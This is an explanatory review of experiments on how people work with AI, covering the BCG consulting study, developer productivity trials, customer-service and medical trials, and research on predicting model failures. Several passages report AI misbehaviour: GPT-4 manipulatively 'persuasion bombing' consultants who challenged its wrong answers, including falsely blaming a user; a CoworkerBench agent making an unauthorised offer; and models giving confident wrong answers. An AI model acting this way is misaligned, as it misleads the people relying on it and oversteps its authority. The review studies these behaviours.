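Even without AI, coherence was a weak clue to correctness. In the group without AI, correct memos scored only about 0.6 points higher for coherence than wrong ones, while scores typically varied by about two points. The clue is weaker still when a reader compares memos from people who used AI with memos from people who did not. A manager who usually treats muddled writing as a warning will miss a mistaken analysis in a fluent memo. Finding the mistake would require going back to the interviews and the spreadsheet, which is most of the work of the case, so polish increases the effort of checking in the worked decision.

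The graders were scoring the reasoning and had no instructions to look for errors, so their scores do not measure how often an attentive reader with access to the evidence would have missed the mistake.

### How far the results reach

All the experiment's evidence about tasks outside the frontier comes from one case, which the researchers revised and pretested until GPT-4 failed it. The 19-point fall measures how strongly a wrong answer from GPT-4 can influence consultants, but not how often they will meet such answers at work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the single task "an inherent limitation", but argue that even one difficult task can disproportionately reduce overall performance if users rely too heavily on AI. That may be true where such a task is important or common, but the experiment did not measure either. Later workplace trials cover other kinds of work.

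In the working paper, the researchers reported that GPT-4 was so capable that they struggled to design a task on which skilled consultants would consistently beat it. They needed several attempts, with help from BCG staff who knew the work well. Consultants in 2023 may therefore have met few such tasks, and would have had trouble identifying them in advance.

The shoe tasks and the clothing case differ in how they were graded, as well as in how well GPT-4 could do them. The shoe tasks have no single correct answer, so a persuasive plan with a serious commercial flaw could still earn a high grade. In the clothing case, only one brand is correct, and choosing another counts as a failure even if the argument for it is good. Dell'Acqua and colleagues defend the two measures by noting that BCG also judges written work by its quality and analysis by whether it is right, though they acknowledge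 that subjective grades may be biased. They designed the two sets of tasks to be equally complex, and 11 senior BCG executives confirmed that both drew on skills that matter in the job. Consultants may still have thought one set more suitable for AI than the other.

The researchers registered their design, outcome measures and main analyses in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out favourable results when comparing people with and without AI. They disclose in a note that this plan did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The registration therefore does not similarly support the frontier as an explanation for the difference between the two sets of tasks. A stronger test would sort many tasks into the two categories beforehand, then measure whether AI helped in one and hurt in the other.

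For the question of delegation, it matters more that participants never had to predict where GPT-4 would fail or choose which tasks to hand over. Each person had one set of work, with or without the tool, and 97.6 percent of those with access used it at least once. This design can detect people trusting wrong answers, and over-reliance was the experiment's main finding, but it can hardly detect people avoiding a useful tool because they fear unpredictable errors.

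The cause of that over-reliance is also uncertain. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard argues that consultants trusted GPT-4's analysis and had no obvious signal that the task was beyond it. Alternatively, some may have had doubts but not wanted to spend more time on the case. Unlike those on the shoe tasks, they could stop early, and AI users finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner on average. Consultants who suspected an error and submitted the memo anyway would look the same in the data as those who suspected nothing. The rewards and a senior BCG manager's statement that time taken does not affect performance reviews once work meets its deadline make that second explanation less likely. Still, the penalty fell only on the bottom 5 percent, while about 35 percent of AI users got the answer wrong.

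The experiment also did not vary how predictable GPT-4's failures were. If the chat tool had warned users that GPT-4 often overlooks details in interviews, and the errors had then disappeared, that would be good evidence that unpredictability caused them. Without such a comparison, the results are consistent with that explanation but do not test it against the alternatives.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier. If a model solved the Kleding case, researchers would need a new case to repeat the test. The experiment's finding about people would not become obsolete, because the case served only to expose consultants to a plausible wrong answer.

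### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4

Asking the model to justify itself is an obvious way to check its work. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, studied 72 BCG consultants who tried this on the clothing case. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Dylan Walsh's account for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how the replies changed as consultants pressed harder.

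When consultants first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and other information. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same recommendation. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of logical argument, friendly language and claims to credibility. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the user, who it claimed had provided no financial data. Randazzo and colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

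The worked decision assumed that a check had a fixed cost and caught every error, but consultants who questioned GPT-4 spent time doing so and often got only a longer defence of the same mistake. A consultant could become more confident in a wrong answer after what seemed like a responsible check. The researchers recommend that people check facts outside the chat and that firms use separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. Walsh reports no trial of either remedy.

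The logs don't show how many wrong answers the persuasion caused, because everyone in this group had challenged GPT-4 and no comparison group received plainer replies. The case also mostly shows how the model responded when it was wrong. A model should defend correct answers too, so a firm defence is a problem only if it looks the same whether the model is right or wrong. Researchers would need to record challenges to correct answers as well and test whether users could tell the difference.

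Stephen Downes, a commentator on online learning, objects that the study used an old model. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and says a business student might reasonably defend a different choice against a professor. The first objection is fair, since later models may respond differently to a challenge. There is some reason to reject the second, because 84.5 percent of consultants working without AI chose the same brand, out of three, as the people who wrote the case. That level of agreement is hard to explain if the evidence supported several brands equally well, though some arguments for another brand may still be reasonable.

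### Three styles of work

A second paper by Randazzo and colleagues, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, sorts the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the clothing case by how they used it. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh gives the rounded shares as 60 percent "cyborgs", 14 percent "centaurs" and 27 percent "self-automators".

Cyborgs worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They broke the problem into steps, asked for revisions and disputed some of the answers. Centaurs did the analysis themselves and used the model for limited jobs, such as explaining a method or improving their prose. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators gave the model all the material in one or two prompts and accepted what came back. Forty-four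 percent of them submitted the output unchanged, and the rest edited it only lightly.

Self-automators came closest to delegation, although they still submitted the memo under their own names. They made up more than a quarter of a skilled group who knew researchers were watching. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that self-automation is much more widespread in many other organisations, but the experiment did not cover those organisations.

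Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, write that cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then believed the confident justification it produced for a wrong answer. Active involvement therefore did not always protect people from being misled. Unlike the other two groups, the centaurs had their own analysis to compare with the model's.

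The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs' accuracy may partly reflect greater skill or care. There were also only about 34 of them. An experiment that assigned styles at random would test whether the centaur style itself improves accuracy. Candelon and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for high-stakes decisions that need maximum accuracy, and would reserve full automation for routine work.

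The working paper describes centaurs as "highly attuned" to the frontier, but the reasons they gave in interviews were more general. Some wanted to avoid depending too much on AI, and some felt uneasy about taking credit for its work. Such caution protects people from errors they have not foreseen, but it limits their use of AI just as much on tasks the model does well. On the shoe tasks, consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text got better grades, so a centaur's restraint might have lowered the quality of the work. A consultant would have needed to know beforehand whether GPT-4 could do each task to choose the better style for it.

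## Other workplace trials where AI helped and harmed

Consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did not choose which tasks to give GPT-4. In most other workplace trials, participants could follow or ignore the AI case by case, so the results also depend on how well they chose. These trials cover programming, customer support, small businesses and medicine, with models ranging from the GPT-3 generation to the coding agents of late 2025.

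### Developers who expected to be faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the trial in the first half of 2025. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

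The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Those took 19 percent longer, although everyone had expected the opposite.

| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

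The developers were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make, and doing the work barely changed their minds. A developer who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, so ordinary work gives little feedback on whether AI saves time. One participant, Philipp Burckhardt, later wrote that AI may have "even hampered my efforts", Fortune reported.

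Becker and colleagues told developers to use AI only as much as they found helpful on the tasks where it was allowed. A developer who knew which tasks AI would slow down could have done those without it, and access to AI would then not have slowed them down on average. But screen recordings show that developers used AI on about 84 percent of the tasks where they could. Some said that taking part in the experiment had led them to use it more than was useful, though the researchers found no clear link between such reports and the slowdown.

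The developers used AI too much, but they did not trust it blindly. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of code it wrote. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. Checking took little time in the worked decision, but these projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. A developer could spend a good deal of time on prompts, reading and repairs in a failed attempt and still have the original task to do.

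AI slowed developers down more on tasks they had rated as familiar before the coin flip. Their comments fit this pattern. One estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer changes code. Another said that AI could not beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of a project. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate, since they collected the ratings for only the latter half of the tasks and examined 21 possible explanations with a small sample. Still, the developers could have chosen to do familiar tasks themselves without knowing anything about the model.

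The developers misjudged AI's average effect on their own work, and an accurate estimate would have given them a reason to use it less. The trial does not show that unpredictability caused this mistake. Unpredictable successes may have kept them trying AI, since any new task might be one it could finish quickly, but the experiment did not test this.

### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9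 percent more, so both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially.

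The developers who held back tasks evidently believed they knew where AI would help most. The trial could not test those beliefs because it never included the tasks, and the developers in the first trial had also been confident. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the tasks that were included. It estimated that AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample. This suggests that developers had some ability to predict where AI would help, although the difference is modest and the data have the same selection problems.

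Fear of unpredictable errors was not keeping these developers from using AI. By late 2025, METR had more trouble finding people who would work without it.

### Customer support and small businesses

The best-known study of AI in customer support, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found a similar pattern across tasks with much older technology. It covered 5,172 support workers at a large company, where an AI assistant suggested replies during technical-support chats. AI Native Landscape, a summary site, dates the data to 2020–2022 and the tool to the GPT-3 era. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the same worker gained more on relatively rare problems, where people have less training and experience, than on common ones.

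In both the support study and METR's first trial, AI was more useful for work the person knew less well. Workers usually know whether a problem is new to them, so familiarity can be a good guide to when to use AI as an assistant. But it can be a poor guide to when to delegate, because workers are least able to spot a wrong answer when the problem is unfamiliar.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that novices in the support study improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced workers gained less and sometimes gave slightly worse service. A manager can use this finding to decide who should get the tool, but a novice can't use it to work out which of the tool's suggestions are wrong.

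An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found clearer harm among the best workers. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied chat staff who handled refunds, returns and similar problems on Taobao, the company's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly gave some of them an AI assistant, built in 2023 using its Qwen models, that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. On average, workers with access finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

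Workers who had previously received low ratings gained most. Ratings fell for those in the top fifth, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. Ni and colleagues attribute this to disrupted routines. Staff handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly in its later stages. If that explanation is right, the AI could have caused this harm without giving any wrong answers. By the consulting study's definition, these chats would be outside the frontier for the best workers and inside it for the others, with the same assistant.

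In Kenya, by contrast, an AI business adviser helped owners whose businesses were already doing well. Otis and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners, some of whom could consult a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. Average business performance did not change, but owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did worse than similar owners without the adviser. Unlike with a suggested reply about a refund, the quality of business advice may not become clear for months, and the owner has to decide which suggestions suit the business. The opposite results for high and low performers could come from the advice itself or from how owners chose among the suggestions.

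AI does not reliably help the weakest performers most, because the pattern reverses between settings. Prior attainment may not predict gains at all. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants studied a technical subject with or without a language model. The average gain was significant but very uneven. Students' grades and prior knowledge did not predict who benefited, but a measure of how competently they interacted with the AI did.

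### Physicians who received wrong advice

Medical trials can measure over-reliance more directly, because researchers can plant the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six cases.

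Physicians given the unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct more often, in 90.5 percent of cases compared with 76.1 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points. If all of that loss came from the three cases with altered advice, accuracy on those cases fell by about 37 points.

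NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the model. The physicians had therefore asked for the advice that misled them, and the course did not prevent the harm. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap between the groups may have come from losing good advice rather than from getting bad advice.

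A radiology experiment shows how a record of correct advice can make later wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

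| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better on the misleading cases, but even the most experienced group got more than half of them wrong. The radiologists had watched the system on a few cases before relying on it, as a careful new user might. Ten correct answers in a row would be unlikely from a system that was wrong at random 30 percent of the time, so their early trust was reasonable. It misled them because the researchers had arranged for the later cases to be different. A real system can mislead users in the same way if the cases they first try it on are easier than later ones.

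Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. According to Margondai and colleagues, the AI helped some radiologists and made others perform worse, with no predictable pattern. Years of experience, speciality and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

This is consistent with the mammogram study. An experienced radiologist may reject more of the AI's wrong suggestions but also more of its right ones, and the two effects can cancel out. To predict who would benefit from AI, a hospital would have to know how each radiologist responds to both right and wrong suggestions.

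There is good evidence that doctors reject correct advice. Margondai and colleagues discuss another radiology experiment, by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, and others may have ignored good answers.

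This under-reliance occurred without any sign that physicians were avoiding the tool because its errors were hard to foresee.

Physicians may also find it hard to learn from an AI system's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a system that wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw outcomes showing that all were equally sensitive, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Gans's model, by contrast, assumes that users learn from such evidence.

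### Evidence across many experiments

Pooling trials is useful because their individual results vary so much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to analyze studies of generative AI only, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Both papers report Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means that one group did better by half the typical spread of scores.

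| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people do better than they did alone, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. The 2026 analysis has only 171 results for the comparison with the stronger of the two, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Removing the outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

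In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have matched the AI's score. When the AI was better, people's attempts to choose when to overrule it made the results worse on average. If all errors were equally serious, they would have done better by knowing only that the AI was more accurate overall and accepting every suggestion.

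One experiment in the 2024 analysis kept the AI's accuracy at 73 percent across two tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Ideal choice between the two, if their errors are unrelated | 88% | 95% |

The last row is a simple calculation of how often at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right. With birds, people using the AI came within five points of that ideal. With hotel reviews, they fell 19 points short and did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. The AI's average error rate was the same in both tasks, so it cannot explain the difference. Unpredictability might, but people's skill also differed between the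 tasks, and nobody measured how well they could foresee the AI's errors.

The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, which have open-ended outputs such as text or images, they did slightly better (g = +0.19), though only 34 results covered creation and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks often combine a part that needs human insight with routine content that AI can supply. People can also keep the good parts of a flawed draft, which they can't do with a wrong diagnosis.

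The contrast between the consultants' shoe tasks and their clothing case may therefore partly reflect a general difference between creating and deciding, as well as where GPT-4's frontier lay.

The 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance most on tasks where the AI alone outperformed them, mainly decision tasks. On creation tasks, people and AI performed about equally well alone. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This division resembles delegation, and it depends on someone knowing which parts to give the AI. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

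These comparisons between types of task and ways of working are exploratory, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The 2026 analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to appear long after the models they test, so it describes how people worked with earlier generative models better than how they work with the agents of late 2026.

### Trials of agents

No 2026 field experiment seems to have used current agents to repeat the consulting study's comparison of tasks inside and outside the frontier. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* noted in May that the productivity studies it reviewed had all tested code-completion or chat tools. METR's follow-up included agents, but it let developers choose their own tasks and could not measure the effect reliably.

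The nearest thing to a field test of delegation is another Alibaba experiment, with an agent that the company developed in May 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 customer-service chats from August 2024. Alibaba first separated standard problems that the agent might be able to solve alone from those that needed a person. The standard problems made up less than 10 percent of chats. It then randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on these chats while handling the rest themselves, and 345 to handle every chat without the agent. Supervisors could take over at any time, and monitoring software also passed chats to them when it detected trouble.

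The agent shortened the standard chats and had little effect on how often customers returned with the same problem within a week, but it substantially lowered customers' ratings. Workers preserved the quality of service when the software handed over a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's ability. They did less well when it handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated, sending fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, limited the damage better.

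Alibaba had tried to predict where the agent would succeed. It identified suitable types of problem, but could not tell which chats within those types would go wrong. The company relied on someone noticing those failures as they happened. This kind of check can replace prediction only if it comes early enough. If an agent annoys a customer for five minutes before a person takes over, the customer may get the right answer and still be annoyed.

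The workers also had less reason to protect quality on the chats they supervised. Their pay for standard chats depended on the number completed, while pay for other chats also included a quality bonus. Some of the lower effort may therefore reflect the kind of incentive problem that Huang and colleagues model, rather than difficulty foreseeing the agent's errors. The agent also improved chats it didn't handle, because supervisors gave more attention to the customers they served themselves. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality.

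*(Im)Paired Programming*, a July 2026 study, links faster work with coding agents to a poorer understanding of the code. Programmers who understand less of an agent's code would presumably find its mistakes harder to catch.

More recent agents can do the technical part of many office jobs well and still fail in less visible ways. *CoworkerBench* (November 2026) placed agents in an organisation as coworkers and found that they passed 92.8 percent of technical checks but only 69.7 percent of organisational ones, such as whether they had the authority to make a promise. In one case, an agent rebuilt a schedule and informed everyone, but also made an offer it had no authority to make, which a manager who looked only at the finished schedule would have missed. Among 305 failed runs by the strongest agents on tasks with both kinds of check, 79 percent had passed every technical check.

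Professionals also did 27 of the tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 points on most organisational ones. On discretion and fairness, which include keeping a confidence, its lead was only one point, with an interval from 11 points behind to 15 points ahead. These results compare agents with people, rather than people with and without AI, so they do not show which tasks are outside the frontier. But they suggest that a manager deciding whether to delegate should consider what an agent could disclose or promise while working, as well as whether it can finish the job.

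## Experiments on whether people can predict where AI will fail

The workplace trials mostly recorded what people did with AI, while other studies have directly measured what people expected of it on each task. Typically, participants see some of a model's answers and estimate how likely it is to get another question right, and the researchers compare the estimates with the model's results. The best-known studies tested models released between 2020 and 2023, so the failure rates they report are out of date, but their evidence on how people form expectations has aged less.

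### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try a model on every question, so users have to infer its abilities from the few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function. It maps one question and the model's answer to a person's belief about whether the same model will answer another question correctly.

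To measure it, they showed each participant 15 pairs of questions. The participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how the model had answered the other and could revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing the answer did not change people's estimates. People who had seen a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, would not expect that to reveal anything about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and took most of the later questions from those. The program scored 0.81 at identifying such pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect,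 so people were generalising in fairly regular ways. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

People can generalise about a model's abilities in a consistent way and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly followed a soccer team's changes of position in one question but failed on another with nearly the same wording. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem, "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but cannot reliably recognise examples of it. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models that did well on one prediction task often did badly on another from the same dataset.

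Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison in which participants predicted how both people and models would answer chemistry and logic questions. When participants were confident that a person would be right, that person usually was, but their confidence was less reliable for models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so this is weak evidence for a general difference.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

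A benchmark tests every model on the same questions, but users choose which questions to give a model. Let h(x) be the share of a model's use that goes to question x, and let t(x) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The model's accuracy in use is then

Σ h(x) t(x).

A better model has more questions with t(x) = 1, but it also changes what people ask, and so changes h(x).

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that always get arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions on each of the three subjects. The user finds that the first model can only do arithmetic and gives it only those 100 questions, which it answers correctly. The user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes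 it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 100 wrong. The second model is therefore 67 percent accurate in use, compared with 100 percent for the first, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

Whether the user is worse off depends on how harmful errors are. If the user gains 1 from each correct answer and loses L from each error, the total is 100 with the first model and 200 − 100L with the second, so the second is better if L is below 1. In the worked decision, an error lost ten times what a correct result was worth. At that ratio, the second model would leave the user with a net loss of 800.

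To score real models, Vafa and colleagues used the formula

score = tb + α(1 − t)(1 − b),

where b is a person's belief that the model will be right and α is the weight on wrong answers relative to right ones. A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and about 91 percent when α is 10. The researchers estimated beliefs with the BERT program, averaged the scores over 500 sampled pairs of questions, and divided by the highest score possible given the model's answers.

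| Threshold for using the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. A likely reason is that people who see a model answer correctly become more confident about its other answers, including the wrong ones, and they saw more correct answers from GPT-4.

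This result suggests that GPT-4's failures were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models. It doesn't show that better models are more dangerous when stakes are high, though people often read it that way. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. Judging from the figures, people gave those questions a little over a 60 percent chance of success, whichever model was answering. Because of the final division, a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and users trust 63 percent of those answers, while another gets 60 wrong and users trust 61 percent. The first has the worse score, but its users accept about 13 wrong answers instead of 37. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is also only 0.013, and GPT-4 still came first at stakes like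 those in the worked decision.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that "human projection" explains many of these mistakes. People assume that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for AI. They also think of ability as a single scale, so they take failure on an easy question as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. This reasoning works well for a student taking an exam.

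The researchers tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for adults recruited online. Its errors were almost unrelated to how hard people found the questions. They then paid one group to predict ChatGPT's answers and another to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

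| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Forecast for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success rate | about 80% | about 80% |

On average, the 911 people in the ChatGPT group expected it to get 80 percent right, which was almost exactly its true score. But they did not know which questions it would get wrong. If they had acted on these forecasts, they would have relied on ChatGPT too much for easy questions and too little for hard ones.

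Participants then saw ChatGPT pass or fail one question and revised their forecast for another. As the theory predicts, they raised their forecasts more after a success on a hard question and lowered them more after a failure on an easy one. The effect of difficulty was about half as large for failures as for successes.

However, the questions people find hard are sometimes the ones models get wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. Models almost always did worse on questions that people expected to be harder. The result may differ partly because the questions varied so widely in difficulty, with additions alone ranging from one digit to 100 digits.

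More recent work also gives mixed answers. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments better when human experts rated those results as easier and more feasible to predict. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people could often foresee an image classifier's mistakes, although some mistakes baffled them. But Kelly and colleagues found that 2026 models did best on the logic puzzles that people found hardest. People who use human difficulty as a guide therefore need to know whether it works for their kind of task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a measure of difficulty that differs systematically from people's. Automated predictions of failure can use that measure, but users can't see it.

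People also misjudge where AI will save them time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants accurately predicted how long tasks would take them alone but, like the developers in METR's trial, overestimated how much AI would help. They expected AI to speed up 18 of the tasks, but it significantly shortened only three. On average, it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and nothing on easy ones.

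### No safe range of easy tasks

Even where models make more errors on harder questions, users can't assume they will get easy ones right. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which a model never failed, and mostly did not find one. The main exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model answered even 60 percent of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, and showed no clear gain on easy tasks.

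A user who learns that a model can add 50-digit numbers might then trust it with "Add 3913 and 92", a simple request that Zhou and colleagues say can fail. The same sum written with a plus sign might succeed. Later models were generally less sensitive to wording, but the problem persisted in some cases at every level of difficulty.

The models also became less likely to avoid a question they could not answer. Early models often refused or produced text that did not answer the question. In later models, training with human feedback replaced much of this avoidance with plausible wrong answers, and it almost disappeared in GPT-4. Avoidance also did not rise reliably on harder questions. Some of the earlier avoidance was just rambling, but even rambling alerts a user that the model has failed. In the worked decision, the firm would lose only the chance of a correct result from an obvious failure,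 whereas an unnoticed error costs it 100.

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and they did not reject more answers on harder questions, even though they could tell the questions were hard. They came close to reliably catching errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields.

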